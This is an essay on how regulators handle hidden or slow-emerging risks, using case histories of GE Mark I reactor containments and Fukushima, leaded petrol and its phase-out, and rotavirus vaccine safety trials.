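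In the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, whereas experts had mostly worried about a break in a large pipe. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the lesson. Better use of operating experience might therefore have revealed a danger that even a successful full-scale test of a large pipe break might not have.

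### The 1972 memos on containment

During the cooling hearings, the AEC's staff privately discussed another part of the reactor, the containment. A conventional "dry" containment is large and strong enough to withstand all the steam from a broken pipe. A pressure-suppression containment can be smaller and weaker because it condenses the steam. General Electric's designs force the steam through a pool of water, and a Westinghouse design passes it over ice. General Electric's first version, the Mark I, usually had a light-bulb-shaped chamber around the reactor and a doughnut-shaped chamber below it for the pool. NDTV reported that the company marketed the Mark I as cheaper and easier to build, partly because of the small containment.

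Stephen Hanauer, a senior member of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, set out his objections in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, a memo dated 20 September 1972. The small building is safe only if the water condenses the steam as fast as it arrives, and he listed several ways for steam to get past the water. For example, relief valves connect the two chambers, and a valve that sticks open lets steam bypass the pool. At the Quad Cities plant, five of these valves had recently stuck partly open, and the position indicators had failed to show it, even though engineers had modified them in response to earlier concerns. The approved test programmes did not check the strength or leakage of the wall between the chambers.

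Hanauer also reported that the AEC had reconsidered ten-year-old test results from General Electric. It now believed that the company had misinterpreted them by using data from tests that did not match accident conditions, and that the AEC had been wrong to accept the company's interpretation. Overheated fuel can also produce hydrogen, and the same amount makes a more explosive mixture in a small building than in a large one. Owners of the smaller General Electric containments therefore had to fill them with nitrogen to keep oxygen out.

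Hanauer gave the design some credit because water in the pool would wash radioactive iodine out of the steam. General Electric said this would reduce the iodine by a factor of 30,000. He found that "hard to swallow" and wondered why the company didn't do an experiment to measure it. He thought the design's disadvantages outweighed its advantages. He proposed that the AEC discourage the design and, perhaps two years after adopting the policy, stop accepting it in new applications for construction permits. Existing plants would have kept their licences.

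Five days later Joseph Hendrie, another senior official, replied in *Note to John F. O'Leary* (Hendrie, 1972). He called the idea attractive in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But the whole industry, the AEC's regulators and its outside safety advisers had accepted pressure suppression, and he warned that a reversal, "particularly at this time, could well be the end of nuclear power". He thought it would call into question the operation of licensed plants, might make some plants under review impossible to license, and would cause more turmoil than he could stand thinking about.

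Hendrie's reasons all concerned the consequences of changing course, and his note contains no argument that the design was safe enough. He expected serious consequences even though Hanauer had not called for any existing plant to shut. Regulators often set stricter standards for new buildings without closing old ones. But the cooling hearings were under way and critics were already demanding closures, so an official finding against the design would have given them a strong argument. Hendrie therefore had reason to expect trouble, but this does not show that nuclear power would have ended.

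Senator Robert Stafford questioned both men about the memos at a Senate hearing in February 1980. Hendrie sent Stafford written answers in April, and later told him he believed the answers had addressed the senator's concerns. In a letter to the subcommittee's chairman (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980), Hendrie also defended other internal notes from 1972 to 1974. He said they were often cryptic, contained some attempts at wry humour and some bad temper, and were easy for outsiders to misread.

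However, in a 2011 interview with the Center for Public Integrity, he said of the line about turmoil, "I think I really meant it." He recalled "serious questions" about pressure suppression but said it had seemed in many ways a good way to deal with a loss of coolant. The AEC had already been licensing plants that used it, so declaring it unacceptable seemed to him "more of a tearing up of a regulatory structure than was justified".

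Hanauer had changed his mind by then. In June 1978, he wrote that the problems with both kinds of containment could be solved and that the design was safe and could be licensed. His statement appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, the staff's formal response to his original concerns. This is evidence that the warning in his 1972 memo was not simply ignored.

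Between 1972 and 1974, engineers reviewing large-scale tests for a later containment, the Mark III, also identified forces from steam, air and surging water in the pool that nobody had considered when licensing the Mark I plants. The NRC wrote to the plants' owners in 1975, and they tested and analysed the effects. In a December 1989 ruling, enclosed with *2.206 Regarding BWR Design Problems* (Butler, 1990), the NRC reported that the owners of all 24 American Mark I reactors had completed the modifications they had proposed to meet the new criteria.

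### Hardened vents and Fukushima

These modifications dealt with a broken pipe, the accident engineers had designed the containment for, but not with a melted core. According to the 1989 ruling, the chance that a Mark I containment would fail after a core melt was between 10% and 90%. At Peach Bottom, a typical Mark I plant in Pennsylvania, analysts estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 100,000 per year, lower than at the other plants in the same study. The NRC therefore judged the overall risk to be low and refused a petition to fix or close all General Electric reactors.

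Multiplying those figures gives a yearly chance of between one in a million and about one in 110,000 that the core is damaged and the containment fails. If the estimate held for all 24 reactors, the chance of at least one damaged core over forty years would be about 1%. But if analysts had underestimated the chance of a melt, the containment might provide little independent protection, as the Ergen task force had warned in 1967 about large reactors.

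One remedy was to let steam out before the containment failed. Emergency procedures already called for this, but at some plants the steam would have passed through sheet-metal ducts built for only a few pounds per square inch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 157* explains that high pressure would burst these ducts and release the gas into the reactor building, where it could damage equipment and hamper recovery. A "hardened" vent is a pipe strong enough to carry the gas outside. If the vent draws from above the pool, the gas passes through the water first, which removes some of the radioactive material.

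NRC staff compared several improvements by how much radiation exposure each would prevent per million dollars spent, measured in person-rem, the total dose to everyone exposed. Bringing forward a planned rule on power failures would avert 990 person-rem per million dollars. Adding vents raised the figure to between 4,060 and 9,630, while adding either a backup water supply or a more reliable way to lower the reactor's pressure reduced it to below 300. The staff recommended an order requiring the full package, but the commissioners chose a voluntary approach for vents.

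In *Installation of a Hardened Wetwell Vent* (September 1989), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited reactor owners to install these vents. If an owner declined, the Commission would analyze that plant separately and order a vent if the analysis supported one. The staff would assume that each vent cost $750,000, or $18 million for all 24 reactors, unless an owner supplied another figure. The staff expected reliable venting to make core melts caused by the loss of long-term cooling about ten times less likely.

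The staff had also concluded that the vent valves should have a power supply independent of both normal and emergency alternating current. The letter asked owners how much this would add to the cost but did not require it of volunteers.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi station in Japan, where five of the six reactors were Mark Is. The American Nuclear Society says the loss of power caused by the tsunami led to the damage to the fuel, reactors and containments. Without cooling, fuel can melt inside any kind of containment. *Fukushima Happened. Now What?*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, blames power supplies that were too alike and too close together at four of the units, and says the two newest units had better systems. At least one of those two was also a Mark I, since five of the six reactors were. The comparison is rough, because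 both newer units were already shut for inspection and their fuel was giving off less heat.

The containment design mattered more once cooling had failed. Pressure rises sooner in a small containment, so operators have less time and need the vents more. The operators at Fukushima could not vent successfully. In *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that this contributed to core damage, to the failure of containment functions under heat and pressure, and to the hydrogen explosions that destroyed three reactor buildings. A larger dry containment might have given the operators more time, but nobody can say whether that time would have been enough.

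A ban in 1972 might not have prevented the accident. Hanauer's proposal concerned future American applications, and the oldest Fukushima reactor was already running under Japanese regulation. Acton and Hibbs (2012) conclude in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* that the accident was avoidable, but a better containment was not the only way to avoid it. Better flood protection or a surviving power supply could have interrupted the accident before the containment was needed. The Japanese government's investigating committee found that people had underestimated the tsunami risk for years, according to Frontline's *Yotaro Hatamura*, an interview with the committee's head.

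In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC ordered American owners of Mark I and the related Mark II reactors to install reliable hardened vents that could help prevent core damage even during a long power failure. In June 2013, it replaced that order with a stricter one, which required the vents to also work after the core had melted, in extreme heat, pressure and radiation. One reason was the relatively high chance that these containments would fail after a core melt. The commission also considered requiring filters on the vents, but left that for later rule-making.

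### What retrofitting achieved

In the simple model of reversal cost, a regulator can either withdraw a harmful product or leave it in place. Retrofitting is a third choice, and it made existing plants with these containments safer without closing them. Owners strengthened parts of the structure against forces that the original designers had missed. The NRC extended the use of nitrogen to all Mark I and Mark II containments, which lowered the risk of a hydrogen explosion inside them. Even the vents, at $750,000 each, seemed cheap compared with the loss of a power station. When General Electric defended the Mark I in March 2011, it could point to changes from the 1980s, as IndustryWeek reported in *GE Defends Nuclear Plant Design* (2011).

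Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from calculations and component tests, because engineers can't melt the core of a working reactor to test a new vent. The changes also left the basic design in place. A dry containment protects people largely through its size and strength, while a vented one also needs valves to open at the right moment. Hanauer had complained in 1972 that valves did not have a very good reliability record. Venting after a core melt also deliberately releases some radioactive material to avoid a larger uncontrolled release.

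Retrofitting was also slow. The 1989 programme came twenty years after Oyster Creek began operating. The 2013 order gave owners until June 2018 at the latest to improve the vents from the pool chamber, and until June 2019 to add a similar vent from the chamber around the reactor or show that they were unlikely to need one.

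## Leaded petrol and harms that take decades to show

The harm from leaded petrol built up over years and could be mistaken for ordinary ill health or poor schoolwork, whereas a failure of a reactor's emergency cooling would be obvious within hours. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and most American cars ran on it by the time federal regulators first ordered refiners to reduce the lead in 1973.

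### Knock and the ways to stop it

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Compressing the mixture harder gets more work out of the same fuel, but ordinary petrol in the 1920s burned too suddenly under the higher pressure. This made a sound called knock and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), said that cars used only about 5% of the energy in their petrol, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). In December 1921 his laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would stop a gallon of petrol from knocking.

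*ETHYL*, a history of the fuel (Kovarik, 2005), reports that a penny's worth of the lead additive treated a gallon of petrol. Thomas Midgley, who led the work at GM, expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and its part-owner DuPont became partners with Standard Oil of New Jersey in the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive.

Other additives also prevented knock. Petrol with 10–20% alcohol resisted it as well as leaded petrol did, and oil companies already sold benzene blends. Yet Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. A month later, Kettering conceded that alcohols, benzene and related compounds allowed high compression without knock, but said GM could not get the same result from the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply.

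Kovarik calls the industry's denials deceitful, and the private letters support him. In September 1925 a Standard Oil executive wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as leaded petrol or better.

It is harder to say whether anyone could have supplied a substitute to the whole country at a similar price. The Ford Motor Company, GM's competitor, reported that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to produce. If Ford was right, lead's price advantage was small, because a gallon of blended fuel would have contained one to four cents' worth of alcohol, which would also have replaced some of the petrol.

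### The refinery deaths and the pause in sales

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), one of the service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year and because ordinary use of the fuel "should show whether there is a risk to man". His plan depended on learning from use, but nobody arranged to monitor the users. Rosner and Markowitz also report that when the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but that there were no experimental data.

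In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died within days. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. They had worked with the concentrated additive, so their deaths were little evidence of whether the diluted fuel was dangerous, but New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol.

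The federal Bureau of Mines then published reassuring results from tests in which animals breathed engine exhaust. GM had paid for the study, and the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation the right to approve anything the bureau published. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, called for an investigation by a public body beyond suspicion.

Ethyl suspended distribution on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, opened a conference on leaded petrol two weeks later. He told the participants that no federal law gave the Public Health Service power over such a product, even if it proved harmful. Any ban would have to come from states and cities.

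Much of the argument was about who bore the burden of proof. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that city health statistics gave no grounds for stopping sales. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of use should already have revealed any poisonings. The public did not know that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the manufacturers should have to show that the fuel was harmless before selling it widely. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. If he was right, Hayhurst's 27 months without reported poisonings were weak evidence of safety.

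### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a publicly funded expert committee to report by January 1926, if possible. The committee first met in June and could have followed new users of the fuel for only a few months, so it looked for people who had been using it for years. It found them in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where some garages still had supplies.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) gives the full results. Doctors examined 252 men in October and early November 1925. They checked the men's blood for stippled red cells, which can indicate that the body has absorbed lead, and measured the lead in their faeces.

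| Group | Men | Lead in faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | low |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | practically the same |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | slightly higher |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | higher again; 15% of men above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | over 80% of men above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |

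The study had some strengths. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his work history knew which fuel he used. The factory workers served as a check on the methods, because an examination that found no sign of lead in them would have been useless.

The doctors found no clear lead poisoning among the men who used leaded petrol. The garage workers seemed to be storing a little lead, but not enough to cause symptoms. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that suitable regulations controlled it.

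However, the men had used leaded petrol for only about two years, and the committee said its negative result held only for that period. It warned that longer use might lead to poisoning or to chronic disease "of a less obvious character". As with slow injuries in drug trials, examining more men that autumn would not have shown whether longer use caused harm.

The study was too narrow as well as too short. It included no children, who later proved more vulnerable than adults. The doctors tested muscle strength, blood pressure and eyesight, and asked about memory, but none of this would have revealed a small loss of intelligence. The study also had too few men to reliably detect even a recognisable illness. If leaded petrol had made one exposed man in 100 ill within two years, there would still have been about a 26% chance that none of the 134 exposed men in the study had the illness.

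The streets were also much cleaner than they later became. Leaded petrol never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, whereas Kovarik puts its share at 90% of American petrol between 1930 and 1976. Both groups of drivers in the study worked from the same city. If exhaust had contaminated the air they shared, comparing them would have missed much of the effect.

The committee warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those it had studied. It said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money. But this was only a request, and Ethyl could resume sales whether or not anyone did the research.

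### Who studied lead after 1926

The Public Health Service did not continue the work. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, argued that because the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies under the service's supervision. He then ran much of the research himself, as a professor at the University of Cincinnati and director of a laboratory named after Kettering.

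Kehoe held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, and that it is harmless below a threshold far above the public's exposure. He put the threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Because these were the levels at which he expected noticeable symptoms, a child could suffer a subtle injury and still count as healthy.

Anyone who disagreed had to demonstrate harm, while a company that profited when none was found controlled the most relevant research. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered him research funding and, when he refused it, threatened to sue him.

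The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from everyday surroundings kept contaminating his samples, and in 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. This undermined Kehoe's argument that the lead in people's bodies was natural, because the apparently normal people Kehoe used for comparison had also absorbed industrial lead. The 1925 study had the same problem, since even laboratory staff with no known exposure had lead in their samples.

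Patterson had shown that people carried far too much lead, but not how much it harmed them. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for differences in social background. A study like this can't rule out every other explanation, but researchers in other countries found the same pattern.

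### How engines and refineries came to need lead

Car makers designed engines with higher compression because they could count on fuel that would not knock. Lead also protected the valve seats, the surfaces against which an engine's valves close. *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites vehicle studies suggesting that engines built for leaded petrol needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon to avoid damage. Withdrawing lead immediately would therefore have damaged some cars and farm machines.

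Refiners depended on lead for a different reason. They could make knock-resistant petrol without it, but this required other processes or ingredients, and they had little reason to build the equipment when they could buy a penny's worth of lead instead. The longer lead stayed cheap and legal, the more refineries would need new equipment if lead were removed.

### Catalytic converters and the phase-down

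Dependence on leaded petrol ended only partly because of concern about lead poisoning. In 1970 Congress required car makers to cut three other pollutants by 90%. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, favoured the catalytic converter, a device that uses platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so from the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded petrol, and filling stations across the country installed pumps for it.

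The catalytic converter made withdrawing leaded petrol much cheaper. Owners did not have to rebuild their old engines, because they could keep buying leaded petrol until they replaced their cars. As more owners did so, fewer people stood to lose from a ban.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of all their petrol from 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of federal judges set the rule aside in 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before acting. Half a century after the conference, the burden of proof had moved closer to where Henderson had wanted it.

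The companies kept opposing the phase-down and, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011), tried to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985. In 1985 about 40% of petrol sold was still leaded. Some owners put leaded petrol in newer cars, which damaged the catalytic converters.

In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), the EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues supplied the analysis for a much stricter rule. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, they estimated that the benefits of removing more lead would exceed the costs by $700 million in 1985 alone, largely through lower medical and car maintenance bills. The EPA lowered the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986, which left enough lead to protect old engines.

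Refiners could trade lead rights, which made the change easier for those with older equipment. A refiner that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to another, and the EPA also proposed letting refiners save rights for later. For example, a refiner that sold 100 million gallons with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon when the limit was 0.5 would have 20 tonnes to spare. Another refiner selling the same amount at 0.2 grams, after the limit had fallen to 0.1, would need to buy 10 tonnes. Trading gave the second refiner more time to adapt without raising the total lead that the rules allowed. However, saving rights risks putting more lead into the air later.

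By 1995 leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of American petrol sales, and a ban on its use in road vehicles took effect in January 1996. Most of Europe had stopped selling it by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### How much damage it did

Blood tests give the clearest measure. According to Kovarik, American children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood when the phase-out began, and 3.6 by 1996. In the early 1990s health authorities lowered their definition of lead poisoning in children to 10 micrograms per decilitre, a level the average young child had exceeded in the mid-1970s.

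Children also took in lead from old paint, food and water, so the phase-out of leaded petrol can't explain the whole fall in blood lead. But blood lead also fell in other countries when they removed lead from petrol, which makes it unlikely that petrol was a minor cause.

Estimates of the benefits in money depend on what economists count. A later EPA review credited the recommendation to eliminate lead from motor fuel with $6.7 billion in net benefits, compared with the $700 million for 1985 alone, when the stricter limits applied for only half the year. In 1985 the EPA was still gathering evidence on whether lead raised blood pressure, according to its announcement of the new limits, and a link to heart disease would greatly increase the estimated benefits. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that a worldwide phase-out would save more than ten times its cost in health care.

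These estimates concern the harm that a phase-out would prevent. An estimate of the total harm since 1923 would be much less certain, because researchers long had trouble measuring lead in children and would have to infer earlier generations' exposure. They would also have to separate the effect of petrol from that of paint and other sources.

### Leaded aviation fuel in 2026

The 1996 ban exempted aircraft, and most small American aeroplanes with piston engines still use a leaded fuel called 100LL. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its final plan to replace this fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, reports that the FAA will first compare three unleaded fuels, with results due in spring 2027.

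The FAA approved a 100-octane unleaded replacement fuel for all piston aircraft in 2022, but only four airports sold it four years later, according to *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, by the pilot Papaefstathiou (2026). He attributes the slow adoption to institutions that put their short-term interests first, not to any difficulty with the chemistry.

The FAA's plan suggests that the practical obstacles are larger than he allows. Even after a fuel is approved, each aircraft needs at least a new fuel label, revised operating information and a logbook entry before using it, and some may need changes to the engine. The makers of the three fuels all support mixing their product with 100LL, but none supports mixing it with a rival's. A pilot who fills up with one unleaded fuel might then land at an airport that sells only another. Owners and airports also worry about costs and who would be liable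 if a new fuel caused damage.

Offering unleaded fuel alongside leaded has not been enough so far to end the use of leaded fuel in small aircraft. *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that an airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel over two years even though it also offered unleaded. Replacing old cars solved much of this problem on the roads, but owners often keep small aircraft flying for decades. The FAA's deputy administrator has called the schedule for the national changeover aggressive, according to *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026). The agency does not expect to set detailed dates for it until late 2027.

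## Rotavirus vaccines and the price of detecting rare harms before use

Leaded petrol slowly harmed almost everyone, whereas RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, injured only about one in 10,000 vaccinated children, usually within a week or two. The vaccine protected against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every child by the age of five. Doctors in rich countries can replace the fluid a child loses, but in poor countries many children die of dehydration.

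### RotaShield's year on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998, and medical bodies recommended it for all healthy American infants. The injury linked to the vaccine was intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of the bowel slides into the next. Some infants need surgery, and the condition can be fatal if untreated.

The trials before licensing had produced weak evidence of the problem. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, against one of 4,633 in the comparison groups, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. But three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill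 within a week of a dose, so the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after licensing.

By 7 July 1999, the national reporting system had received reports of 15 cases, 12 of them in infants who fell ill within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by coincidence in the week after a dose. The 12 reported cases did not exceed the number expected by chance, but doctors report only some of the cases they see.

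Two other sources gave similar evidence. At a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years (one infant-year is one infant followed for a year), against 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate in the same week was 292. Neither study had enough cases to be conclusive. The Californian estimate of the relative risk was 5.7, but the data were compatible with values from 0.7 to 50.

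The CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. More data were due within months and the winter rotavirus season had not begun, so a pause would do American children little harm. Wyeth, the manufacturer, suspended distribution in July and withdrew the vaccine in October. On 22 October the advisers dropped their recommendation because they had concluded that the vaccine did increase intussusception, as the CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* explains. Nobody in the United States had come to depend on RotaShield, so withdrawing it there caused little disruption.

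About 600,000 children had received the vaccine, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). One died and a few dozen needed surgery, according to *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* (Los Angeles Times).

Estimates of the risk vary by a factor of two or three. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The review *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives one in 4,670 to one in 9,474. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* cites one in 10,000, with a range of one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. At these rates, RotaShield caused between 50 and about 130 cases among the children who received it.

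### The rule of three

A simple calculation shows how large a trial must be to say anything about a harm this rare. Suppose a harm strikes each person independently with probability p. The chance that all N people in a trial escape it is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a trial with no cases, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

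p ≈ 3/N

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, if no case appears among N people in a trial, the true rate is probably below 3/N, at 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a trial of that size would have less than a one in twenty chance of finding no cases.

If none of the 10,054 infants vaccinated in RotaShield's early trials had developed intussusception, the rule of three would have ruled out only risks above about one in 3,350, and the risk investigators later found was smaller. By the same rule, a trial needs about 30,000 vaccinated infants (3 × 10,000) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that strikes one infant in 10,000. An equal placebo group brings the total to 60,000. Engineers use the same arithmetic to work out how many miles a driverless car must cover without a death.

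### Why natural cases raise the number needed

Infants sometimes get intussusception without being vaccinated, so a single case after vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. When the drug company Merck planned a trial of its rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, its statisticians assumed 50 natural cases per 100,000 infants a year. They planned to count cases over a total of 102 days for each infant, spread across three doses, which gives about 1.4 natural cases per 10,000 infants. If a vaccine causes one more case per 10,000, the rate rises to 2.4, and investigators have to tell the two rates apart even though both counts vary by chance.

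A standard approximation for the number of infants needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (b − a)²

Here a is the rate without the vaccine and b is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a = 0.00014 and b = 0.00024, n is about 300,000 infants per group. The trial would need about 600,000 infants in total, as many as received RotaShield while it was on sale. If the vaccine caused only one extra case per 20,000 infants, each group would need more than a million.

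A rare harm is easier to detect when researchers know how soon after vaccination to look for it. Among 35,000 vaccinated infants, only about one natural case of intussusception should fall within a week of any dose. RotaShield would have added between three and eight cases, mostly in the week or two after a dose, and that cluster would be easy to notice.

### Two trials with more than 60,000 infants each

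Merck used this knowledge of timing in its trial, which began in 2001. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how an independent board learned of each confirmed case and whether the infant had received vaccine or placebo. The board could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated group had significantly more cases within either a week or 42 days of a dose.

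The other check, made at the end of the trial, required the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk to be 10 or less. The trial expected only about eight cases within 42 days of a dose, and eight cases split evenly between the two arms would only just have met this standard. Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until the result met the standard, and it needed one extra group.

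In computer simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing the trial. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping the trial early, depending on which RotaShield study the simulation used. A similar trial before 1998 would probably have caught the problem after a handful of infants were injured.

The work involved more than 500 sites in 11 countries, and staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose. The Los Angeles Times reported that RotaTeq cost $800 million to develop, and GlaxoSmithKline said it had spent about $500 million on a rival vaccine, Rotarix. The search for one side effect made both projects much larger, though those sums cover far more than that search.

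Neither trial found an excess of intussusception. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases among RotaTeq recipients and five among placebo recipients within 42 days of a dose. The estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial could not exclude a several-fold increase. RotaTeq cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%. In GlaxoSmithKline's trial, six infants who received Rotarix and seven who received placebo had intussusception within 31 days of a dose.

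### What monitoring found after licensing

Both vaccines slightly raise the risk of intussusception. *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014) examined American health plan records covering more than 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq. Its main analysis included only vaccinated infants, which avoids comparing them with unvaccinated children who might differ in other ways. It found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. For Rotarix, researchers in Mexico and Brazil found about one extra case per 51,000 to 68,000 infants, according to MDedge's *New rotavirus vaccine raises intussusception risk*.

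| Vaccine | Infants vaccinated in trials | Cases in trials, vaccine against comparison | Later estimate of extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | 10,054 | 5 against 1, in unequal groups | 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 12,000 |
| RotaTeq | 34,035 | 6 against 5 | about 1 in 67,000 |
| Rotarix | 31,673 | 6 against 7 | 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 68,000 |

At the rate of extra intussusception cases later found for RotaTeq, the 34,035 vaccinated infants in its trial would have had half an extra case on average. By the rule of three, the trial would have needed about 200,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extra case. To distinguish the extra cases from natural ones over the full 102 days, it would have needed about ten million infants in each group.

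Combining trials doesn't solve the problem of detecting rare harms. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants*, a meta-analysis, counted 37 cases of intussusception within a year in the vaccinated groups and 37 in the others. A year of natural cases can easily hide a small rise in the week after the first dose.

Monitoring also took time. WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009) reports that in December 2008, more than two years after RotaTeq was licensed, the organization's safety committee considered the evidence sufficient to rule out a risk of intussusception as large as RotaShield's, but not a much smaller one. Results differ between countries. *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination* reports no apparent increase in intussusception among Japanese infants.

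The remaining risk is small compared with the benefit. In Mexico and Brazil together, Rotarix caused about five deaths a year and prevented 1,300. Delaying the vaccine for a trial large enough to detect those five deaths would have done more harm than good.

### Deaths while poor countries waited

When the United States withdrew RotaShield, rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, but only 20 to 40 of them were American. The same delay for further testing would therefore do far more harm in some countries than in others. The CDC acknowledged in 1999 that its advisers' decision might not apply where the disease did more damage.

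The next vaccines arrived in 2006, seven years after the withdrawal. The World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended them only for regions where trials had shown that they worked, and asked for trials in poor countries before extending the advice. This caution was reasonable because other oral vaccines had worked less well there. According to Glass and colleagues, trials in Africa and Asia found the new vaccines 50% to 64% effective, and WHO recommended worldwide use in 2009. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) notes that no low-income country had added a rotavirus vaccine to its national programme by July 2011. By 2020, more than 100 countries of all income levels had done so.

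Bhan and Green argue that the failure to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. The bioethicist Charles Weijer had made a similar case earlier. According to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, he calculated that RotaShield would at worst have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year, while rotavirus was causing 600,000.

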